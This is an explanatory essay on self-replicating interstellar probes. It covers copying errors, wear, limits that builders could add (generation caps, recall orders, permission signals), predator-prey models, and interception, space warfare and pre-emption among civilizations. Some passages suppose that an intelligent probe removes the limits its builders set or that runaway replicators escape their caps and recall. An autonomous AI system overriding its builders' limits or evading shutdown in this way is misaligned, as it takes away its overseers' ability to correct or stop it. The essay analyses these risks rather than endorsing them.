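Digital instructions are easier to protect than machinery, because a bit is either right or wrong and a machine can restore its exact value. Suppose a blueprint has 10^13 bits, a little over a terabyte, and copying gets one bit in 10^9 wrong. Ellery and Eiben's *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* describes that error rate as routine for space systems. Each copy would then have about 10,000 errors.

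Now suppose the machine makes three independent copies and takes the majority value of each bit. A bit comes out wrong only if at least two copies are wrong in the same place. The chance of this is 3 × (10^-9)², or 3 × 10^-18. The whole blueprint would then average 3 × 10^-5 errors, so only about one blueprint in 33,000 would contain an error.

That is still too many for a galaxy, because Barlow's plan needs about 4 × 10^11 replicators and about 12 million of them would have a faulty blueprint. With five copies, an error gets through only if three are wrong in the same place, and the expected number of errors across all the blueprints falls to 0.04. Ellery and Eiben suggest five copies, modelled on the Space Shuttle's five computers. They would also add error-correcting codes, which use a few check bits to locate and repair mistakes and take up less memory than full copies.

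These calculations assume independent errors, but a fault in the copying head could put the same mistake into every copy. Errors also build up in storage. If radiation flipped 1% of the bits in each of three copies before the probe compared them, a majority vote would leave 3 billion errors. A probe on a billion-year flight would need either enough power to check and repair its memory regularly or a much stronger error-correcting code. Ellery and Eiben concede that error correction may only slow evolution.

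### Wear in the factory

A worn machine can make a bad part even from a perfect blueprint. Kowald stresses that the probes in his model decay even though no bit changes in their computers.

Ellery replies that precise measurement and calibration could maintain manufacturing quality. This is plausible because a factory does not have to use its parent's tools as its standard. Atoms of the same isotope emit light at the same wavelengths everywhere, so a machine can check its length measurements against those wavelengths. Three metal plates ground against one another in turn become flat even if none was flat to begin with. Each generation could correct errors of size and shape with methods like these instead of passing them on.

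Worn materials are harder to deal with. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, points out that furnaces need heat-resistant linings, and making the linings requires a furnace. He knows of no process-by-process study of how a factory starting from raw rock could make both. Making parts from metal powder avoids melting the metal, but Centauri Dreams' *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026) notes that the method needs long, hot furnaces, which also have linings. Marinko thinks ageing in flight is an even harder problem, because the oldest working spacecraft are only about 50 years old.

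Freitas and Merkle expect a replicator to wear out or suffer damage after some finite number of copies. This does not stop the spread if the replicator makes enough good copies first. If each probe launches two copies and each copy has a 90% chance of working, the chance that the line dies out is about 1.2%. If each copy's chance of working is 50% or less, the line is certain to die out.

Ellery also argues, in general terms, that the expansion continues as long as the probes replicate faster than they fail. He cites Ashworth (2022), who concludes in *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered* that probes may spread freely through a galaxy if the initial conditions are favourable. Fast replication answers the objection that individual probes will fail, but not Kowald's objection. If every copy is worse than its parent, making more copies only delays the end of the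 expansion. But if copies vary and some are as good as their parent, the better ones will leave more descendants, and selection will help maintain quality.

### Tipler against Sagan and Newman

Machines that do not break down might be dangerous to their builders. Tipler argued in 1980 that self-replicating probes would have reached us if other civilizations existed. In 1983 Carl Sagan and William Newman replied that no cautious civilization would build such probes. They argued that a mutated probe might destroy its builders' home, or ignore every limit on reproduction until the machines had turned all the matter in the galaxy into copies of themselves.

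Ellery puts their estimate at about 10^47 probes after 150 generations. Even at 30 grams each, that many probes would weigh about a thousand times as much as the Milky Way, so the machines would run out of matter long before then. Travel time would also slow their growth, because probes inside the expanding region would have to cross it to find new material. But they could still use up everything within reach, only more slowly.

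Tipler had already accepted that mutation was a risk. He argued that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead, and could design the probes so that a mutated copy would never start working. Wiley suggests that a simple checksum might be enough. This is a number calculated from the blueprint that almost always changes if the blueprint does.

Wiley agrees with Tipler. Exploring the galaxy would take about 10^11 replications, while a human body goes through about 10^16 cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. Even if machines copied themselves no more reliably than cells, the risk of a cancer-like failure across the whole galaxy would be about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer.

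The comparison is less reassuring for the reachable universe. To fill four billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, the machines would have to copy themselves 4 × 10^20 times, 40,000 times the number of cell divisions in one body. They would have to be far more reliable than cells. Majority voting among seven independent copies could make the blueprint reliable enough, with an expected 0.14 errors in all 4 × 10^20 blueprints, but nobody has shown that a factory could be as reliable.

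Wiley also argues that the two sides have different machines in mind. Sagan and Newman's fears apply to a probe only slightly more advanced than ours, while Tipler's supporters imagine one at least as intelligent as a human, which would notice if its copies were defective. But a probe that understood its own design that well might also be able to remove limits its builders had set.

Abstaining would work only if everyone did it. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, doubts that a ban could hold across a galaxy, because a few individuals might eventually be able to launch probes illegally. Ivliev expects cautious builders to audit the copying and keep the ability to shut down each outpost. That control weakens with distance, because an order takes a century to travel 100 light years and never reaches the most distant machines.

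### Limits that builders could add

Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, proposes a cap on generations. He based it on telomeres, the ends of chromosomes, which shorten each time most human cells divide until the cells stop dividing. In his design, a machine's memory ends in a tail of blank cells. Before copying itself, the machine physically removes one cell from its tail, and the offspring gets a tail of the same reduced length. A machine with no tail left cannot copy itself.

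If every machine builds two more per generation and keeps working, the population triples each generation. A single machine would become about 1.6 million after 13 generations and about 280 billion after 24, roughly enough for every star in the Milky Way.

A machine needs a second counter to make two offspring with identical tails, and Ellery identifies this counter as the weak point. If it fails, the machine can keep copying itself without limit, much like a cancer cell. As a last defence, he suggests storing a computer virus in the machine that would disable its neural networks if it started on a third offspring.

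A cap on generations would do little to limit direct launch, which needs only about four. The first generation could involve 165 billion probes, so builders would also have to limit the number of offspring, using the kind of counter that Ellery found vulnerable.

Builders could instead make the machines depend on a scarce ingredient. For replicators on the Moon, Ellery and Eiben suggest shipping sodium and chlorine from Earth, because the Moon has very little of either. Without them, the machines could not make certain magnets, clear glass or silicone plastics. This limit is sturdier than a counter, which can break and leave a machine free to copy itself, because a malfunction would not supply the missing elements. However, Ellery says that cutting off supplies would not work for interstellar probes, which have to use whatever materials they find.

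Barlow suggests that the outposts nearest Earth request permission to continue every 100 years. If 1,000 years passed without approval, they would signal the whole network to stop building probes. He would also send most stars only scouts that cannot reproduce, which would cut the number of full replications about a thousandfold.

All of these limits share a weakness, because a machine that loses its limit and still works will outgrow the others. Suppose the cap is 13 generations and one machine loses it in the tenth. The capped machines stop at 1.6 million. By generation 23 the runaway machine and its descendants are as numerous as the capped machines, and by generation 26 they outnumber them 27 to 1. If one machine in a billion lost its cap through a fault, a population of 280 billion would include about 280 runaways. To prevent this, builders would need several independent safeguards that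 are very unlikely to fail together.

### Would mutants eat the others?

Some mutants might attack other probes, because taking one apart could be easier than mining and refining rock. In 2005 Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that such predators might keep the number of probes too low for us to notice.

Forgan tested this with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use for predators and prey. At each star, the numbers of prey R and predators P follow

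dR/dt = bR(1 − R/K) − dRP and dP/dt = gRP − mP,

plus terms for probes travelling between stars. Here K is the number of prey that the star could support, b is the prey's growth rate, and d is the rate at which predators destroy them. Predators multiply at a rate g by eating prey and die at a rate m. Forgan placed 500 stars in the part of the Milky Way thought to be most suitable for life and linked them in a network along which probes could spread.

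When every star had the same values, the populations rose and fell for a while and then settled down. When Forgan varied the prey's growth rate from star to star, the oscillations continued. Large numbers of prey survived in every case, and he concluded that predators do not explain why we see no probes.

The size of the surviving population depends on numbers that nobody can measure. Without travel between stars, the prey population settles at R = m/g. With Forgan's values, each star has about 1,000 prey and 430 predators. It could support 20,000 prey without predators, so the predators reduce the prey by 95%, and with other values they could reduce it further. But the predators are probes too, so there would still be probes around the star.

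Wiley adds that predators would struggle to catch the probes at the front because they cannot easily chase a probe between stars and also have to stop to make copies. A predator that appears east of the starting point can leave a "shadow" of unvisited stars behind it, but it cannot stop the probes heading west from reaching the far edge of the galaxy. Predators could enclose the whole expansion only if they appeared on every side, which would require frequent mutations.

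Forgan's predators can eat only other probes. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, think mutant predators would probably keep the ability to use raw materials. In their model, the predators drive the original probes to extinction and then keep multiplying. In one example, the predators grow on raw materials alone at 75% of the original probes' rate, so the expansion continues.

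Chen and colleagues also warn against a safeguard, code that stops a probe from gathering resources once it no longer recognises the original probes as its own kind. Linking the two abilities makes it more likely that one mutation will damage both. The result could be a predator that feeds only on the original probes, the case in which their numbers stop growing exponentially. Chen and colleagues treat this as a design failure because they want the probes to spread. Builders who wanted to limit the spread might see it as a way to do so, but an unreliable one, since a later mutation could restore the ability to use raw materials.

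## Could anyone else stop the expansion?

If the machines neither wear out nor obey a built-in limit, only an opponent could stop them. An opponent could prevent the launch, catch the probes in flight, destroy them on arrival or defend a border against them. Its chances are best before launch and in places it already occupies. After launch and outside those places, the probes have most of the advantages.

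### Before launch

The energy needed would not deter a civilization that already spans several stars. Armstrong and Sandberg's full launch plan needs only six hours of the Sun's output. Launching a single 20-kilogram fusion probe at half the speed of light, with a launcher that wastes half its energy, would take 5.6 × 10^17 joules. A large power station generates that much in 18 years, so a ban would have to bind every group with access to a large power station's output.

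Armstrong and Sandberg expect some of those groups to want to go. They mention people who want to spread value through the universe, space enthusiasts, some religious groups, and criminals or oppressed minorities trying to escape. A ban fails if even one group breaks it. Suppose a thousand groups can launch. For a 90% chance that none does in a million years, each must have less than a one in 10 billion chance of launching in any given year.

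Inspectors would have little time to react once a launch began. A launcher that accelerates a probe at 10,000 times Earth's gravity brings it to 80% of light speed in 68 minutes, and light takes about 17 minutes to cross Earth's orbit. An electromagnetic launcher of that kind would be hard to hide because its track would be 600 million kilometres long. A replicator would be easier to hide, since a 30-gram seed could leave on an ordinary rocket, land on a distant comet and build its launcher there. A craft as fast as Voyager 1 needs less than 300 years to get 1,000 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. Monitoring launchers would therefore not be enough, and inspectors would have to control the replicators themselves or watch every body on which one could grow.

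One actor might be able to enforce a ban alone. According to an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, whoever first builds part of a swarm around the Sun could keep others from leaving, for instance by blocking the laser beams that push their craft. Rivals would struggle to catch up because the leader's collectors would cover about 80 times their original area after four years of growth, so a rival who started then would have to invest about 80 times as much. The essay presents this as a danger, because one company or state could decide the long-term future for everyone. A commenter replied that nobody could develop the necessary technology in secret, since it would take a research effort larger than the Apollo programme.

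Existing law barely addresses this question. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, quoted in Common Wealth's *Star Wars*, gives all states free access to celestial bodies and forbids them to claim territory there. A ban on self-copying probes could build on the treaty's requirement that governments supervise private missions, but the treaty creates no inspectorate. Monocle reports that in 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a working group to recommend, by 2028, ways to prevent an arms race in space. The group's subject is weapons, not self-copying probes. Rivalry also makes agreement harder, and 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that competition over space could raise the risk of war between great powers.

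There is still a reason to try early. In *Where are the aliens?*, Sandberg told Wiblin and Harris (2018) that light can now travel between any two living humans within a seventh of a second. Once their descendants have spread far enough, they will be unable to coordinate, so he suggests working out beforehand which rules should hold for all of them. Even a temporary ban would allow time for this, and at Ord's rate of loss, waiting a thousand years would forfeit only about 0.00002% of the reachable volume.

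### Recalling a probe

After the launch, the builders could change their minds and send an order to stop. Suppose the order leaves t years after a probe that travels at a fraction F of the speed of light, and needs τ years to catch up. In that time the order covers τ light years, and the probe, which has been flying for t + τ years, has covered F(t + τ). Setting the two distances equal gives

τ = Ft / (1 − F).

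A probe at half light speed with a head start of 100 years is 50 light years away when an order leaves at light speed, and the order catches it 100 years later. At 99% of light speed, the probe is 99 light years away after the same head start, and the order gains only one light year per century. The order catches up after 9,900 years, and the sender waits another 9,900 years to learn whether it worked.

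This formula assumes that space does not expand. In an expanding universe, the event horizon adds an absolute deadline for sending the order, because light that leaves today can cover only 16.5 billion light years of comoving distance. If a probe averages a fraction F of light speed, and the order leaves when light could have covered a comoving distance s since the launch, the order catches the probe when light could have covered s / (1 − F). That distance must be less than 16.5 billion light years, so s must be less than 16.5 × (1 − F) billion light years. The last column of the table converts this limit into years.

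| Speed of the probe | Time for an order to catch it after a 100-year head start | Latest time after launch at which an order can leave and ever catch it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 100 years | 12 billion years |
| 80% | 400 years | 3.7 billion years |
| 99% | 9,900 years | 170 million years |

An order sent after this deadline never arrives. A probe that launches once and coasts is easier to catch, because the expansion of the universe slows it. For a probe that starts at 99% of light speed, the deadline is about 2.5 billion years after launch.

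Most probes will stop somewhere long before these deadlines matter. To stop a probe travelling at speed v from copying itself in a galaxy at distance D, an order sent at light speed must leave within D/v − D/c of the launch. For a probe at 99% of light speed, that is about 10 million years if the galaxy is a billion light years away. If the target is a star 100 light years away, it is about one year.

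When the order arrives, the machines must also receive it, verify that it is genuine and still have the code to carry it out. If one in a million of 165 billion probes failed to stop, 165,000 would keep flying, and their descendants could settle the galaxies that the others had given up. Builders might also leave out the recall function, because a rival who stole the recall code could shut down all their probes. No order would have to catch up with machines that stop unless they keep receiving permission, as Barlow suggested.

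### Chasing a probe

An outsider has no code to send, so it must destroy the probe. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a group fleeing a dominant power could get away by heading for the edge of the reachable region at close to light speed. By the time the pursuers knew which way it had gone, they could no longer catch it. Sending many probes in different directions would also work, because the pursuers could not follow them all.

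If the pursuers do know the path, they need a faster craft. An interceptor travelling at 99.5% of light speed would take 19,800 years to catch a probe that left 100 years earlier at 99%. It could then destroy the probe easily, because it would be moving at a third of light speed relative to it. At that speed, even a microgram of dust released by the interceptor would carry about 5 million joules, roughly seven times what Armstrong and Sandberg's probe can survive. The interceptor can also be light, since it needs no fuel for braking. Hitting the probe would be hard, because it has a cross-section of one square centimetre and emits no light, and the chase would cover thousands of light years.

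### How much warning a target gets

People in the probes' path, at distance D from the launch, get a warning of D/v − D/c, the travel time of probes moving at speed v minus that of light. The builders have the same length of time after launch to send a recall.

| Distance to the launch site | Warning at 50% of light speed | Warning at 80% | Warning at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 light years | 100 years | 25 years | 1 year |
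| 2.5 million light years (the Andromeda galaxy) | 2.5 million years | 625,000 years | 25,000 years |
| 1 billion light years | 1 billion years | 250 million years | 10 million years |

These times are long by human standards, but the probes are already close when the warning comes. A probe at 99% of light speed has covered 99% of the distance by the time the target sees it leave. If it started a billion light years away, it now has 10 million left to travel. An interceptor that leaves at once at the same speed meets it halfway, 5 million light years out. Galaxies farther along the probes' route have to defend themselves.

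The table also assumes that somebody notices the launch. The swarm around a single star would be hard to spot from a distant galaxy, so many targets would get no warning until the probes began to brake.

### On arrival

A replicator is easiest to destroy just after it lands, before it has built much, but a guard has to find it first. This early stage could last decades, or about 500 years if the machines work as slowly as Freitas's.

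A large ship would be easy to detect while braking. The researcher Beren Millidge, in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, compares the weapons that civilizations in different galaxies could use against each other and finds invasion fleets the least promising, partly because their exhaust would be conspicuous. The extract in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) adds another drawback, the braking fuel that invasion ships have to carry just as probes do.

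A small probe would be much harder to detect. Armstrong and Sandberg's 15-tonne fusion probe would release about 5 × 10^18 joules while braking. If braking takes a year, the average power is 1.5 × 10^11 watts, equal to the output of 150 large power stations. Even if all of this power became light and spread evenly in all directions, the probe would look dozens of times fainter from one light year away than the faintest object Hubble has recorded. Defenders could find such probes only with a dense network of sensors around every star, and in an unsettled galaxy nobody would have built one.

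### The case for the defender

Millidge thinks that once both sides have swarms, distance gives the defender the advantage. Although a laser strikes without warning, because no light from it can arrive before the beam does, an attacker in Andromeda sees a target in our galaxy as it was 2.5 million years ago. The beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so the attacker must aim using information that will be 5 million years old when it hits.

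Suppose the target is a habitat that has changed its velocity by one metre per second in that time. If we ignore the galaxy's gravity, it is now about 1,000 times the Earth–Sun distance from where the attacker expected it. An attacker with 10^35 watts, about 1% of the light of all the Milky Way's stars, could widen the beam to cover the area where the habitat might be and still deliver 1.3 million watts per square metre, about 900 times the strength of sunlight at Earth. If the habitat changed its velocity by 100 metres per second, the area would be 10,000 times larger and the beam would be weaker than sunlight. Defenders who live in small, moving habitats can therefore survive such an attack using little energy.

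A planet cannot dodge a laser beam. Blowing the Earth apart takes 2.2 × 10^32 joules, which the same laser would deliver in about two milliseconds. Focusing the beam on an Earth-sized target from Andromeda would take an array of mirrors a few million kilometres wide. From 100 light years away, an array on the order of 100 kilometres wide would be enough, and a single swarm could supply the energy in about 20 days.

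Swarms lie between these extremes. If one swarm attacked another with a beam wide enough to cover Mercury's orbit, the beam would add about 12,000 watts per square metre to the 9,100 that the collectors receive from their star. This would heat them from 630 K to nearly 800 K, which might disable molecular machinery but would not vaporise anything.

Attackers could also fire projectiles at close to light speed. These can steer on the way, but Millidge expects defenders to push them off course with lasers, which takes much less energy than launching them. The unsigned critique *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* (2026) gives defenders about 4,000 seconds to deflect a projectile that starts one light hour away and travels at 90% of light speed. That is the whole flight time, but light from the launch takes 3,600 seconds to reach the target, so a defender relying on a telescope there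 would have only 400 seconds. In that time, a sideways speed of just over one metre per second would make the projectile miss a habitat one kilometre wide, but missing the Earth would take 16 kilometres per second. Sensors placed far out towards the attacker would give the defender more time.

According to the critique, Millidge's main claim may be right, but several steps in his argument are wrong. For example, he suggests sheltering habitats behind a giant black hole, but the black hole's gravity would bend passing light and focus it into that region. Millidge says he is not a physicist and could easily be wrong about details.

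For two neighbouring stars with equal swarms, *3 stages of competition for the long term future* estimates that defence has an advantage of about 5 to 1, and possibly as much as 20 to 1. At 5 to 1, a defender would need only a fifth of the attacker's power. Replacing damaged collectors probably takes fewer resources than firing weapons across interstellar space, and an attacker 100 light years away has to wait 200 years to see whether a strike succeeded. These ratios are personal estimates, not based on a model. The advantage would also protect a star only against opponents of similar size, since an expansion that controlled a hundred stars could attack its neighbours one at a time with far more than five times their power.

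### The case for the attacker

The same essay estimates that attackers would have the advantage for about the first 20 years after a landing. A settler with a lead of only a few years has no debris field to absorb incoming weapons and no swarm to power a defence, and a fight between spacecraft favours whoever shoots first.

Attack is also easier if the attacker only wants to ruin a place, not keep it. Millidge's argument is mostly about conquest, which requires ships to arrive, stop and hold what they take. But to stop a conversion without holding the place, an attacker has to destroy nearly every machine. If a millionth of a swarm's machinery survived a strike, it would need only 20 doublings to recover. With a doubling time of one year, the swarm would recover 80 years before attackers 100 light years away saw the damage.

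In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith (2025) is surprised at how many people tell him they are confident that defence wins in space. He thinks that if they are wrong, civilizations could be drawn into arms races with neighbours who simply like building weapons.

Writers also disagree about whether a settled universe would be peaceful. Phil Torres argued in Nautilus, drawing on evolutionary biology and international relations, that humanity's annihilation could become more likely after it spreads through space, even if there are no aliens. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, rejects this picture as largely flawed and Hobbesian, meaning that everyone fights because no common authority keeps the peace. If defence is as strong as Millidge believes, neighbours have little to gain from war, a common authority matters less, and nobody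 could dislodge an established expansion.

### A race that nobody can slow

In the model by Hanson and his colleagues, expanding civilizations stop only where they meet. A single civilization's front might also contain rival groups racing one another. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson worked out how such a race would affect the people in it.

Hanson assumed that colonists grow on "oases" such as stars and then launch "seeds" towards others. In his model, the first seed to land keeps the oasis, because nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed stars against seeds travelling near light speed. He also assumed that colonists differ enough in their values, and act independently enough, for selection to work on them, and that technology has stopped improving. He ignored differences in the resources needed for defence.

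Suppose a colony starts with enough material for one seed, grows tenfold every century, and loses all but one in a million of its seeds on the way. After 600 years it can launch a million seeds, and on average one survives. If it waits another century, ten survive, but its descendants fall 100 years behind at every stop. Colonies that launch sooner than 600 years die out, so those that launch at 600 years lead the expansion. Each colony at the leading edge therefore uses everything it has to make seeds and on average has one surviving offspring.

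Hanson also found that these colonists would put far more resources into each seed to make it tougher. If the risk per light year is constant, halving it reduces the number of seeds needed to its square root. A colony that would otherwise need a trillion seeds would need only a million, so it would put up to a million times as many resources into each one.

People who wanted to use their star for something other than expansion would fall behind the leaders. But in Hanson's model, most colonists leave in a hurry to catch up with the front, and large regions behind it keep vast unused resources and a few untouched oases like ours.

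Armstrong and Sandberg answer that selection needs many generations, and direct launch involves only about two. The original builders could then keep their values in all the colonies and keep control of them.

The small gains from extra speed are another reason to doubt that a race would consume everything. Raising an antimatter probe's speed from 99% to 99.9% of light speed would bring it to a galaxy a billion light years away 9 million years sooner. This would take about 24 times the energy, or roughly two days of the Sun's output for the whole launch, before counting extra losses to dust. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% would save only another 0.9 million years, and the launch would take about two months of the Sun's output. Racing teams would soon reach a point where more energy saved almost no time, with nearly all of each star still unused.

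Carlsmith gives two reasons why such a race might happen. Everyone might prefer a slower pace but lack an enforceable agreement, which would leave them all better off. Or some might be "locusts", his word for agents who want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. An agreement cannot help against them because they have no wish to slow down. Hanson (2008) argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during one crucial era. Without that coordination, competition would select their behaviour, as it does among plants and animals.

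### Deadly probes

A civilization could also try to stop others before they start. In the "deadly probes" scenario, an early civilization fills space with machines that destroy any young civilization they find. Sandberg and Armstrong (2013) used game theory to analyze this scenario in *Hunters in the dark*, and their reasoning about pre-emption in *Eternity in six hours*, from the same year, explains the incentives.

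They assume that each civilization would be content if the universe were left alone, but fears that another will take it and use the resources against them. Each knows that the others think the same way, and that a measure one side considers defensive looks like an attack to the other. They conclude that none has a good reason to hold back, because taking the universe first requires few resources and always reduces the risk.

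Whether expanding is the better choice depends on how sure a civilization is that the others will wait. Suppose that two civilizations each give a score of 10 to a universe that nobody takes, 9 to taking it alone, 5 to sharing it after both expand, and 0 to losing it. Waiting is then better only if the chance that the other side waits is at least 83%. If a civilization dislikes expansion enough to give taking the universe alone a score of only 5, the threshold falls to 50%. Even high trust in each rival may not be enough when there are many. If each of 100 civilizations has a 99% chance of waiting, the chance that all of them wait is only 37%. They also cannot negotiate, since most will not know that the others exist.

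This reasoning explains why a civilization might expand early, but it does not make deadly probes likely. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that anyone able to send such probes would have the resources to put them everywhere. Any civilizations the probes missed would then be very rare and would probably live at unusual times or places. We still exist, and our location seems ordinary, which is evidence against such probes.

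The evidence is stronger against some versions than others. Strong radio broadcasts have been leaving Earth for about 90 years. If probes react to radio and attack at 99% of light speed, any base within about 45 light years would have had time to detect the broadcasts and strike. Bases farther away, or those that attack only after we launch something to other stars, would not have struck yet.

### Occupying first

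A milder form of pre-emption is to guard places without destroying anyone. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a dominant group could prevent escapes by sending "police probes" to most of the universe. The probes would use few resources, stay hidden and stop unauthorized building. If someone had already sent such probes, that could also explain why the sky looks empty. The aestivation hypothesis includes a similar idea, since dormant civilizations would need outposts to protect their resources. Sandberg's interviewers suggest we might notice such outposts only when we broke their rules.

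To reach a galaxy first, police probes would have to leave before the fugitives or travel faster. If the fugitives can reach only 80% of light speed and the police can reach 99%, the police can leave up to 240 million years later and still arrive first at a galaxy a billion light years away.

But this is itself an expansion through the whole reachable universe. The guards would need to copy themselves about as many times as machines that convert everything, roughly 4 × 10^20 times to put one at every star, and would face the same copying errors. A guard that lost its restraint would already be in place, with a working replicator and no one ahead of it. The guards would also have to be strong enough to defeat later arrivals, so their owners could use the protected matter whenever they chose. The owners would have a motive, since Bennett and colleagues argue that in a cooling universe even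 inert matter at a uniform temperature is worth controlling.

Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require strong limits on competition, at least against locusts, but he finds the means frightening. Preventing rivals from arising could mean enforcing limits on settlement, reproduction and new technology. The people who impose these limits might be tyrants, make mistakes, or end growth and discovery.

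Those mistakes could be permanent. If settlers cannot be driven out once established, whoever launches first sets the rules for every galaxy the probes reach. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* treats the chance that events within our lifetimes will have such lasting effects as a central question for anyone trying to improve the long-term future. A police force sent out this early would carry its builders' rules, and nobody at home could correct those rules once the force was beyond the event horizon.
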